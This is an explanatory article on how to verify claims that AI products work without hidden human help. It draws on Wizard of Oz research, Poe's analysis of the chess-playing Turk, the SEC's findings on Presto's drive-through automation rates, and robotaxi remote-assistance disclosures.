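# Verifying that an AI system works without hidden human help

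## What counts as human help, and when it is hidden

An autonomy claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system completes a stated task without human help during the task. Companies make such claims about the chatbots, shopping apps, household robots and driverless cars they sell, and laboratories make them about what new models can do. Some of these claims are false or half true because people do part of the job out of sight, and investors, customers and researchers then credit the system with work that people did. Checking a claim requires defining help first, because a person can contribute to a result in several ways without doing the whole job.

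Suppose a customer opens an app and asks for two vegetarian pizzas, one without onions, by seven o'clock. A few minutes later a confirmation appears, and the company credits the order to an AI agent, meaning software that can take actions such as filling in forms and paying, as well as producing text. A person could have helped in any of five ways, and the customer would see the same confirmation each time. An employee may have written instructions beforehand that walk the software through this one restaurant's website. A worker in another country may have read the request and filled in the form by hand. The software may have filled in the form but left the onions on both pizzas, and a worker watching the screen took them off one. A supervisor may have had to approve the order before it went out. Or the software may have drafted the order four times, and somebody picked the draft that made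 sense.

The worker who fills in the form or removes the onions is an operator, a person who does, corrects or steers the work behind the interface. Hidden human help is a broader term for any work by a person that contributes to a result credited to the machine and that the company does not disclose to those relying on the claim. It includes the work of the supervisor and of the person who picked among four drafts. A log is the time-stamped record of every input, output and action in a run, which is one attempt at the task, from request to result. A complete log would show most hidden help, but the customer doesn't have one, and the company that does is the one whose claim is in doubt.

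### Who helps, when, and what the help does

The helpers are often the vendor's own people. Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that scheduled meetings by email. Its creators said in 2016 that they had answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm to do it. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020), a study of the workers behind AI products, cites the case. Contractors are harder to see because there may be several firms between them and the product. Researchers who interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 Parisian AI firms reported in The Conversation that most of the firms' data work went to contractors in Madagascar, where workers mostly earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) traces this outsourcing chain through two French products, a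 canteen checkout terminal and a program that detects shoplifters.

Evaluators and users also help, often without thinking of it as help. A tester who restarts a stalled run or rewords an instruction that the model misread has contributed to the score. A user who asks for the same thing six times and posts the sixth answer online has helped by selecting the answer that others see.

The timing of human help matters as much as its source. Tubaro and colleagues surveyed 908 people who did small paid tasks on a French online platform, interviewed workers and firms, and identified three functions of this work. In preparation, workers record, collect and label the data from which a model learns. In impersonation, they do all or part of a task that the software is supposed to do. In verification, they check and correct the software's output. These functions correspond roughly to help before, during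 and after the system performs a task, but the scheme comes from the study of labour, and the researchers concede that verification can become impersonation when people fix errors in real time.

When a system is claimed to be autonomous, human work counts as help if it can change a result before the user receives it. One transcriber in the study spent six months comparing a voice assistant's transcripts with the recordings. Users already had their answers by then, so her corrections could only improve later ones. At Julie Desk, even once the software existed, staff checked every reply and could change it before it went to the client.

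A helper may replace the machine, correct it, advise it, approve its work or select among its results, and even the kinds of help that sound minor can contribute a lot. Julie Desk's creators said that the software got 80 per cent right and that people corrected the other 20. If that figure applies to single emails, and errors are independent, a meeting that takes five emails to arrange would go through without a mistake only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). With an alert person approving each email, nearly all such meetings would go through, even though the staff's recorded role would be only approval. Selection can make as large a difference, because a system that succeeds once in ten attempts looks highly capable to an audience that sees only the success.

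People write the code and label the data for AI systems, so a definition of human help that counted all of this work would leave no system autonomous. A workable test is whether people must repeat the work for each new task. Someone who corrects a faulty dinner order has to step in again for the next one, while a photograph labelled years ago needs no further work, however many requests the system handles. Written instructions can fall on either side of this boundary. A general guide to restaurant websites is part of the product, but a script that an employee writes the night before a demonstration, for the one restaurant it will use, is help with that demonstration. The company could then truthfully say that nobody intervened during the task, and the audience would still overrate the software.

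### What the published scales of autonomy measure

Engineers have long graded how independently machines work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation (direct control of a machine by a person at a distance) to the SAE levels of driving automation and recent scales for AI agents. These scales measure different things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user, meaning the customer and not a concealed worker. At level 1 the user is an "operator" who directs everything. At the next three levels the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, then an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read an activity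 log and switch the agent off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes several other scales, including one that grades the range of tasks a system can do. Another, by Morris and colleagues, names the role of the AI instead of the user's, so a "consultant" on that scale is an AI that waits until a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures autonomy in use. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. For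 products that other firms build on its models, Anthropic had a model score almost a million individual agent actions from 1 to 10, with higher scores for actions that appear more independent of explicit human instructions.

None of this can confirm an autonomy claim. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how little an agent involves its user, so a dinner app with forty clerks behind it would be at level 5 as long as the customer had nothing to do. Anthropic can examine the requests that reach its model, but it warns that an agent that looks autonomous in that traffic may have human review further downstream, where the company cannot observe it. A buyer who sees only an advertised autonomy level has even less information and cannot rule out human help either.

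Feng and colleagues propose a certificate, issued by an outside body after testing an agent, that sets the maximum level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. This suits a regulator worried about too much independence, but someone relying on an autonomy claim needs a minimum level. Their proposal for an "assisted evaluation" comes closer to establishing one. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a success threshold, a standby helper joins in and keeps a record of every contribution. The helper at first only approves or rejects actions, then does more in each further round until the agent passes. The evaluator derives the level from that record. An outsider has reason to believe the result only if nobody except the standby helper was in a position to help.

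### Good reasons for help, and when silence misleads

Many companies use human help for reasons other than deceit. One reason is safety. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty to give remote assistance to its fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. Companies also use human help to collect training data. As of May 2019, Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones restaurants to book tables, relied on people for up to 25 per cent of its calls, which Tubaro and colleagues describe as an apparent deception that was also a way to train the assistant. The robot maker Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation so that the robots can learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A service may also need human help because it is unfinished. Julie Desk's founders used their eight months of manual work to identify recurring patterns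 in how people arrange meetings, then had data scientists code them.

Whether human help is hidden depends on disclosure, not on the technique. The company 1X sells a home robot, NEO, that remote workers in virtual-reality headsets operate for harder chores. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that owners schedule these sessions themselves, so the help is not hidden from them. A clerk who secretly fills in dinner orders uses a much simpler method, but that help is hidden. A company can also tell its investors about its operators without telling its customers, or the other way round.

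Failing to mention human help becomes misleading when someone relying on the claim that a system works alone would decide differently if they knew about the help. Users don't need to be told that engineers keep the servers running, but someone who lets a scheduling assistant read her mailbox has good reason to ask whether people are reading it too.

Research on concealed labour suggests that firms decide deliberately whether to disclose human work. In *Lifting the curtain*, Gemma Newlands (2021) examined vendors that rent out AI capabilities over the internet. They regularly hid human work when they could, whether it was preparing data, checking output or impersonating the software. They became frank when they needed the client to help train the system, and then had to explain the ordinary limits of a product they were also hyping. BI Norwegian Business School's *How artificial is artificial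 intelligence, really?* (2022) summarises the motives Newlands found, which are that concealment helps firms raise money and avoid awkward conversations about privacy and ethics. Even when human help serves safety, the public may learn of it late. Before 2026, the public was largely unaware of the remote staff behind driverless cars, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report*.

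Tubaro and colleagues also identify cost as a motive. Machine learning needs powerful hardware, scarce specialists and good data, and the most detailed labelling of a single image cost a few dollars when they wrote. A start-up under pressure may find it cheaper to leave the technology out and divide the work among low-paid people. One Parisian entrepreneur told them that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence", but he was talking about his competitors, so his claim calls for some caution. A student who had been an intern at a luxury travel start-up had less reason to exaggerate. The student said the company advertised automated recommendations but did no machine learning and sent the work to Madagascar.

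In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched what they offered in about 60 per cent of them. Newspapers reported that the other 40 per cent used no AI. Even if that was true, the figure does not show how many firms relied on hidden human workers, because a company without AI may be running ordinary software.

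### What each party stands to lose

An investor in a software company pays for the prospect that the millionth request will cost almost nothing to serve. That prospect disappears if every request needs human help. Suppose a company checks every reply, as Julie Desk does, and each check takes an operator one minute. Ten thousand replies a day then require about 167 hours of labour, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and a hundred thousand require about 208 people. Malagasy wages reduce the bill, but it still grows in proportion to sales, and the company has to keep hiring to match. The company may still be a good investment if the share of requests that need a person is falling quickly, but an investor who does not know the operators exist cannot ask whether it is.

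Customers may get a good dinner from a human clerk, but they lose control over who sees their address, card number or conversation. The transcriber whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed deplored the privacy leaks in her job, which the assistant's users knew nothing about. More recently, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Sometimes the contractors also see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which may include where the user lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

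These contractors' work feeds into later versions of the model, not into the answers ChatGPT gives users. A claim that ChatGPT produced a given answer autonomously could therefore be entirely true even though the user had exposed private matters to strangers. A robot in the house also exposes the rooms and the people in them. The head of 1X presents privacy as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up.

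Hidden help gives an evaluator, the person who tests what a model can do, a wrong measurement. If a tester's hint got the model past a step where it would have failed, the score reflects the tester's ability as well as the model's. A strict rule against help can also mislead. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely alone with one that fails unless a user approves an action. Only the first would pass a test of unaided work, but the two pose about the same risk, because anyone willing to click a button gets the same result from both. So the evaluator has to record both how much help the model received and how hard that help would be to get. Even if an expert corrects only one flawed step, that correction may supply all of the skill being tested.

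## How hidden operators pass for machines

Researchers have published detailed instructions for hiding the operator in a Wizard of Oz study, an experiment in which a person plays all or part of a computer system that the participant believes is automatic. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, whose wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain working a machine. J. F. Kelley coined the term around 1980 as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. In his later essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, he recalls that a real curtain separated him from his participants.

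*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes how Kelley developed a calendar program for business people with little or no experience of computers. The program had to accept whatever English they typed, so he needed examples of what they would write. But they would write naturally only to a program that already understood them, so he played the part of the program himself. He first interviewed 23 professionals about their calendars and wrote the functions that stored appointments. He then ran sessions in which he did all the language understanding, and used the sentences he collected to write a first version of the language software. Fifteen people used it while he watched and stepped in whenever it failed, and he extended its dictionary after each session. Once he rarely had to step in, he tested the program on six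 new people without helping it. It handled between 86 and 97 per cent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly he counted errors.

Only that last test measured what the program could do alone. In the earlier sessions, participants saw the combined work of Kelley and his software and could not tell how much each contributed. Good, Whiteside and colleagues applied the same procedure to an email system, aiming to gradually reduce how much help the software needed from its hidden operator.

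Researchers keep the operator secret because people write differently depending on who they think will read it. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993), in *Wizard of Oz Studies*, point out that some of these differences, such as how often a person uses pronouns, are largely outside conscious control, so participants who know that a person is answering cannot simply pretend they are writing to a machine. Studying users of existing software doesn't solve the problem either, because they have already adapted to its limits.

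### Building the simulation

People are poor at imitating computers because people type slowly, misspell words and phrase the same answer differently each time. The computers of the early 1990s did none of these things. At Linköping University in Sweden, Dahlbäck and colleagues built software called ARNE to hide these differences. In one of their simulations, participants believed they were using an automated travel agency for the Greek islands.

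The team first had to choose a system that a person could plausibly imitate. Databases were fairly easy to imitate. The team gave up on a property tax advice program because the unfinished prototype had gaps in its knowledge, and they couldn't devise a task that kept participants away from those gaps. The task also had to let participants use their own words, so participants might be asked to choose wines for a dinner party on a fixed budget instead of looking up a list of facts.

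Next the team wrote about 40 pages of replies for the travel agency's operator and arranged them in menus. Choosing the island of Lefkada brought up a general description, and going down a level brought up a particular hotel. The operator could edit the text before sending it. When a participant ordered a trip, the operator filled in a form and the software composed the confirmation. In a simulation that answered questions about used cars, the operator also used menus to fill in database queries, because a misspelt query would have failed and delayed the answer.

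Delay was harder to hide than bad spelling. As soon as a question arrived, the operator could send the word "Wait ..." with a single menu choice and then look for the answer. Kelley had gained time with a second screen on his desk that copied every keystroke the participant made, so he could start preparing a reply before the participant had finished the question. For the wine adviser, the Linköping team also prepared a fake system crash and restart, which the operator could use when he had no idea what to answer.

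The designers also had to decide what the pretended system would fail to understand. Dahlbäck and colleagues told their operators not to feign any particular limits, because people find it extremely difficult to play a less able listener consistently. A researcher who wants such limits needs software to impose them, such as a program that passes on only the sentences it can analyse. Even without feigned limits, operators playing an advisory system struggled to give the same answer to similar questions, sometimes even from the same user. For some applications the team ran 20 to 40 pilot studies before the simulation satisfied them.

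Later researchers were often less careful, or at least reported less. Riek's *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (2012) reviewed 54 experiments from 2001 to 2011 in which people secretly controlled robots. Researchers restricted what the operator could make the robot say or do in 90.7 per cent of the experiments, but restricted what the operator could recognise in only 11 per cent. Most of the robots therefore had a machine's limited range of responses, backed by an operator's full human understanding. Two of the 54 experiments (3.7 per cent) reported measuring the operator's errors, and 5.4 per cent reported training the operator beforehand. These omissions matter because operators' behaviour can vary significantly, as Schlögl, Doherty and Luz found when they compared three studies in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*. Without a record of errors and training, a reader can't tell whether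 a robot did well because of its design or its operator.

### What the operator does during a session

Operators can't prepare for everything participants may ask. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) analysed video of their own team deceiving 21 people in a food chemistry laboratory. One researcher stood beside the participant and told them that a robot vacuum cleaner would obey spoken commands. The operator, who sat in the same room posing as an observer, used a laptop to produce the robot's voice and a tablet to control its movements.

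When one participant told the robot to move forward and clean, the operator typed "forward" into a prepared sentence and sent it with one hand while reaching for the robot's start button with the other. The robot answered about four seconds after the command. It could start that soon only because the operator had selected the cleaning zone before the participant spoke, since the robot's app took up to 30 seconds to register a zone. The operator had guessed that the participant would choose the nearest pile of dirt first, as people usually did.

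The operator also had to improvise. One early participant used the word "move", which the script did not allow for. The operator accepted it, recorded the decision on a sticky note, and accepted the word from everyone after that. Another participant stopped the robot and announced a new area to clean. The script allowed the robot to ask where to clean, but the operator had been about to send a different line and made the robot reply that it did not understand the request. Porcheron and colleagues concede that this could count as an operator's error. To the participant, it sounded like an ordinary speech recognition failure, and they tried again.

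When the robot stalled later in the same session, the researcher beside the participant said aloud that it seemed to have a problem. The operator typed "I have a problem" for the robot to say, and the researcher went over, adjusted the loudspeaker on top of it and repeated the command. The researcher and the operator had coordinated a repair in front of the participant without appearing to speak to each other. Much of the deception depended on the researcher, who never touched the controls but treated the robot as a machine throughout and gave the participant no reason to doubt that it was one. A presenter at a product launch could play the same part.

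### How often participants noticed

Participants seldom suspected a human operator, even when operators made the mistakes that ARNE was supposed to prevent. Kelley reports that no participant seriously questioned that a computer was acting alone, although its replies contained occasional spelling mistakes and he had told them he would be in the next room watching the printout. His interventions also slowed the program down. Ten of the 15 people in the sessions where he intervened found it too slow, but this didn't make them seriously suspicious either.

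Dahlbäck and colleagues interviewed every participant afterwards to find out whether the deception had worked. Nobody in their first series of studies had suspected a simulation. In a later project with 60 dialogues, two people voiced suspicions, but the team does not report why. In half of those dialogues the participants knew they were talking to a person, so the relevant figure is two out of 30, or about 7 per cent.

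The interviews also suggest that so few people noticed because they misjudged what is hard for a computer. Participants most often named spelling correction and large vocabularies as the hardest things for a computer to handle. None mentioned following a conversation from one sentence to the next, though many of their own remarks made sense only in light of earlier ones. The operators understood these remarks easily, and participants did not recognise this as the impressive part. Some were pleasantly surprised by the system, but none thought it too good to be real.

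Researchers had told these people to expect a computer, and they lost nothing if that was untrue. The low rates of suspicion therefore show how an unsuspecting customer is likely to react. An examiner looking for a hidden person might do better. The most famous attempt of this kind concerned a supposed chess-playing machine.

### Poe and the chess-playing Turk

In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a courtier and engineer, built a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a large box and played chess. Johann Maelzel later bought it and exhibited it in Europe and, from 1826, in the United States. A man hid inside the box. Before each game, Maelzel opened its doors in turn and held a candle behind the machinery. The man moved from one part of the box to another as the doors opened and closed, so spectators believed they had seen the whole interior. The bottom drawer looked as deep as the box when Maelzel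 pulled it out, but its back telescoped, so it left room for the man's legs when closed.

Edgar Allan Poe watched the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 published an essay arguing that it concealed a person. Pollin (1997) reprints the essay in *April 1836 (Texts)*. Poe was right, but Pollin (1997) shows in *April 1836 (Notes)* that Poe took most of his argument from a book by the physicist David Brewster and got much of the mechanism wrong. Poe's 17 numbered observations range from excellent evidence to plain error.

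Poe's best argument concerned a man named Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel and had no obvious job except packing and unpacking. Poe noted that Schlumberger was often visible just before and just after a performance but never during one, and that the Turk had once stopped performing in Richmond while he was ill. The interruption alone could have been a coincidence, but together with his absence from every game it correctly suggested that he was the hidden operator. Poe needed no theory of what a machine can do to draw this inference. Schlumberger was a chess teacher whom Maelzel had hired in Paris. In 1827 two boys in Baltimore had seen him climb out of the box, and a local newspaper had published their account, but Pollin records that it attracted only brief attention. Maelzel went on exhibiting the Turk for another decade.

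Poe also reasoned well about the doors. Maelzel sometimes changed the order in which he opened them, but he always closed the back door of the cupboard before opening the main compartment beside it. Habit might have explained a fixed order, but an order that varied only in ways that would keep a man out of sight was much stronger evidence that someone was inside, even though Poe misunderstood how the drawer worked.

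Other arguments had a true conclusion but false premises. Poe claimed that a real machine would win every game, because making it unbeatable would be no harder in principle than making it win once. Since the Turk sometimes lost, he concluded that it contained a person. But chess computers lost games for decades before they could beat the best human players. Poe also argued that machinery could calculate but not play chess, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess player has to choose. By that reasoning every chess computer would need a hidden person, but a program can choose by a fixed rule, such as scoring each possible move and taking the one with the highest score.

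He made a similar mistake about the Turk's left hand. He thought the operator sat up inside the figure, looked out through its chest and reached across his own body with his right arm to work the Turk's left. According to Pollin, the operator stayed in the box, watched pointers under the board that showed where the magnetised chessmen stood, and moved the arm with a kind of pantograph, a set of linked rods that copies the movement of a hand.

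This also casts doubt on the one experiment in the essay. Maelzel seated the opponent at a separate table and copied the moves from one board to the other. Poe described how an opponent could take back a move just as the Turk's shoulder began to stir, before Maelzel had copied it to the Turk's board. The arm then stayed still, which Poe took as proof that somebody inside could see the opponent's table. Changing the input at the last moment is a good way to find out what a system responds to. But a man who saw only the pointers could not have known that the opponent had taken back the move, so either Maelzel signalled to him or the test did not go as Poe described.

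### When the operator has AI tools

Poe was looking for a person pretending to be a machine. Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed judging machine intelligence by typed conversation, briefly considered the same situation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give the person away at once.

In Turing's day, a fast, correct answer to a long sum was good evidence of a machine, but a slow, wrong one could have come from a machine or a person. In his sample dialogue, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621. The correct total is 105,721. A person might well make that mistake, but a machine trying to pass for a person could make it on purpose.

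An operator with a calculator defeats Turing's test, and one with a chatbot defeats most of the others. The chatbot can do arithmetic, correct spelling, supply facts and write a fluent paragraph faster than anyone can type. It can draft a reply on almost any subject without preparation, whereas the operators at Linköping needed 40 pages of prepared text for a handful of Greek islands. An operator who doesn't have to compose replies also has more time to think and to attend to details that could expose the deception. Poe noticed, for example, that the Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious, presumably because the man inside was too busy at difficult moments to work the extra levers.

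An observer who relies on the old signs of human help could now miss a well-equipped operator, and could also falsely accuse a system that is working alone. In 1993, an answer that changed from one user to the next suggested a person, because computers were consistent. Today's language models often word the same answer differently each time, and they can pause or make arithmetic mistakes without human help.

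Even a perfect method of telling human writing from AI writing could miss a hidden operator. An operator could read a customer's request, decide what to do, and have a chatbot write the reply. A judge would then be right to conclude that a machine wrote the text, although a person made the decision. The vacuum robot in Nottingham posed the same problem, because its voice was synthetic but a person chose the words. The evidence about Schlumberger would still be useful if an operator used such tools, because it concerned whether the performance could go on without him, not how well he played.

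### What researchers owe the people they deceive

Wizard of Oz researchers use the same techniques as a company that fakes a product, but they accept obligations that such a company avoids. Porcheron and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee. After each session, Dahlbäck and colleagues told participants that a person had been answering, explained why they had concealed it, and offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. Kelley expects such a debriefing after every study that uses deception and notes that some studies tell participants about the operator in advance.

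Not everyone accepts that a debriefing is enough. Norman Fraser and Nigel Gilbert, who reviewed the method in 1991, objected on ethical grounds to deceiving people about whom they are talking to. Dahlbäck and colleagues answered that researchers could not otherwise observe language that people do not consciously control. They added that none of their participants had complained, which they thought might be because nobody had felt embarrassed. The participants had also lost little by believing in the machine, since they had only pretended to book a holiday and had spent no money.

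A debriefing reaches only the people who took part. If the Nottingham team had posted a video of the obedient vacuum cleaner without mentioning the operator, viewers would have known no more than a participant who was never debriefed. Readers of a published study also depend on its authors to disclose what the operator did, which is why Riek's counts of unreported errors and training matter outside the laboratory. A start-up that at first does its software's work by hand, as Julie Desk did, is also using Kelley's method, but a debriefing would come too late for customers who had already relied on its claims about the software.

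## Turning a claim of autonomy into a rate that can be checked

Nobody can check a phrase such as "fully automated" until the company behind it states how often people step in. The basic figure is the intervention rate, the share of tasks in which any person acted between the request and the result:

> intervention rate = tasks in which any person acted between request and result ÷ all tasks attempted

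If people acted in 50 of 1,000 tasks, the intervention rate is 5 per cent, and the company may advertise an autonomy rate of 95 per cent. But a system that nobody helps could get every task wrong and still have an autonomy rate of 100 per cent. A buyer therefore also needs the unaided success rate, which is the number of tasks the system completed correctly with no human action, divided by the number of tasks attempted.

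A company can lower its intervention rate without improving the product at all. It can count some helpers, such as its customers' staff, and leave out its own contractors. It can drop tasks from the total, for example those that customers abandoned or that the software passed to a person at the start. It can choose a good month or its best sites. It can also repeat a number from a supplier without knowing what the supplier counted. A claim that deals with all of this fits into a short template:

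> Between [dates], [system and version] attempted [number] [tasks] at [sites]. [Who counted] examined [which records] and found that at least one person acted between the request and the result in [number] of these tasks. "Person" includes [employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, customers' staff]. The system correctly completed [number] of the tasks in which nobody acted.

If the company can't fill in one of the brackets, the buyer knows what to ask about next. Approving a result counts as acting, even if the approver changes nothing. Watching a task without intervening does not count, but the watcher might have stepped in if the system had begun to fail, so the company should state separately how many tasks someone watched.

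### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In four investor presentations between January 2022 and January 2023, the company reported "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 per cent at its largest customer's restaurants. The last presentation also gave "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent. From October 2022, Presto told investors in its registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, examined these statements in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025). Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

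The SEC found that the reported rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Restaurants began using the original version of Presto's own technology in September 2022, and it could not process any order without a human worker. The software converted the driver's speech to text, a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software then turned the confirmation into speech. In June 2023 Presto began a pilot of a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70 per cent of orders until at least December.

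With the original version, a non-intervention rate of 95 per cent and an intervention rate of 100 per cent could describe the same orders. A restaurant manager may reasonably care more about the 95 per cent figure, which reflects how seldom her own staff have to take over. An investor in Presto needed to know the 100 per cent figure, because Presto was hiring, training and supervising the people who entered the orders.

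Presto's executives knew that the terms were ambiguous. In January 2022, while the company was starting to develop its own system, one executive told another that accuracy was not a major concern because humans in the loop could raise it to 95 per cent or more. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues against quoting an "automation rate" to customers, since the term implied that nobody was supervising the system, and the executives then discussed what to call it instead. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95 per cent without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns.

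Outsiders had only the published terms. An analyst who covered Presto's stock had understood the rates to refer to any human intervention. The analyst learned how much the system relied on people when Presto disclosed in a November 2023 filing, after the SEC had begun investigating, that over 70 per cent of orders needed a human agent. News outlets repeated the number, including The Star in *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans*. About four weeks later, Presto clarified that the 70 per cent applied only to the few restaurants in the pilot, and that the figure was 100 per cent at the substantial majority of locations, which still had the original version.

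In the December filing, Presto also disclosed that its non-intervention rate, which still counted only interventions by restaurant staff, averaged 85 per cent across the restaurants using its own technology. Only certain restaurants reached 95 per cent. This suggests that the earlier headline figure was too high for the business as a whole, even under Presto's narrow definition.

The largest customer's restaurants used technology that a supplier, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice restaurant used this technology, and Presto passed Hi Auto's completion rates on to investors without independently verifying them. Presto's executives knew that Hi Auto's system had some human support, but the SEC found that the company did not understand in detail how much it required. The SEC's order does not establish how many of Hi Auto's food orders people handled, so the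 finding that workers entered every order applies only to Presto's own system. A buyer who receives a second-hand rate should ask for the supplier's definition and records, because a seller can pass on a misleading figure without knowing what it measures.

### Advice and control in driverless cars

Unlike a drive-through order, which has a clear beginning and end, a robotaxi ride could count as one task or as hundreds of small ones, and the help it receives may last a few seconds. The industry also distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines in its J3016 standard. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, such as steering and braking, which makes remote driving a form of teleoperation. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice while the car's own software does all of the driving.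 California has aligned its legal definitions of both jobs with J3016, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

Suppose a robotaxi stops in front of some traffic cones, and a human assistant a thousand miles away suggests a path around them. The software checks the path and follows it when the way is clear. The car drove itself throughout by the standard's definitions, but a person worked out how to get past the cones.

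Such advice can decide what the car does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The distinction in J3016 establishes who controls the car's movements, which matters for safety, but an intervention rate has to include both kinds of help.

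Markey had written to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only offer information and advice. Waymo also denied using remote drivers. Its agents have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour when everything else has failed. They may have done so on the road. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that one of Tesla's crash reports to the federal road safety regulator concerned a "remote operator collision".

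Job titles don't reliably show who helps an AI system. Motional told Markey that it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", but it described agents who approve the car's plans or suggest other paths, which it calls "Remote Vehicle Assistance". An investigator who counted only "Remote Assistance Operators" would miss these agents.

### Help per mile, per trip and per minute

Figures published in 2023 by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, show how much the choice of unit matters. The New York Times had reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a car started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, according to the CNBC story that Newsio reposted as *Cruise confirms robotaxis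 rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023). Cruise called this amount of help minimal. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* took the same figures to mean that the remote centre was helping "pretty much all the time".

Both descriptions are defensible. If the cars averaged 12 miles per hour in city traffic, they would take 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles. At 2 to 4 per cent of that time, each session would last about 24 to 60 seconds, and a passenger who looked up at a random moment would rarely find one in progress. But if the average trip was three miles long and sessions occurred at random, about half of all trips would include at least one. In a fleet of 100 cars that each received help 3 per cent of the time, an average of three would be receiving it at any moment.

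Cruise could therefore have used the same log to advertise an autonomy rate of about 97 per cent by time or 50 per cent by trip. The rate by trip is the better guide to whether passengers could have finished their journeys without remote staff. Investors are likely to care more about the rate by time, since it determines how many staff the company has to pay.

Also, not every session was an intervention. Vogt explained that the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before anyone looked. An intervention rate should exclude those requests, because no person acted, but include sessions in which someone confirmed that the car could proceed, however briefly. Cruise didn't publish how many sessions fell into each group, so under these assumptions at most half of all trips involved human help, and the true share may have been much lower.

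### What robotaxi companies disclosed in 2026

Markey asked the seven companies how many sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions involved human input that changed the car's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often people stepped in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its software performs, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. This is a good reason not to count every request as an intervention, but it doesn't apply to the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, calling it a trade secret.

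May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit agencies, objected that companies have no standard way of counting, so their numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. Cruise's figures show this problem, but a company can reduce it by publishing how it counts alongside its number.

Motional reported that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6 per cent by 2026. The company presents the drop as evidence that its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles. They may well have, but Motional didn't report the total number of interactions. If that total grew fifteenfold over the same period, agents would be helping with obstacles about as often as before.

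Waymo withheld its rate, but its letter to the senator contains enough information to calculate an upper limit. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, which comes to roughly 11,800 hours of agents' time a week. Each week, Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips and drive more than four million miles. If each agent helps one car at a time, agents can spend at most about 106 seconds on an average trip, or 11 seconds per mile. Cruise's cars, at the assumed 12 miles per hour, received between 6 and 12 seconds of help per mile.

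Waymo's small staff therefore doesn't prove that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. The real amount of help is probably well below the limit, because agents also spend time waiting for requests and doing other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo also reports that requests per mile have fallen materially, but it gives no starting figure, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

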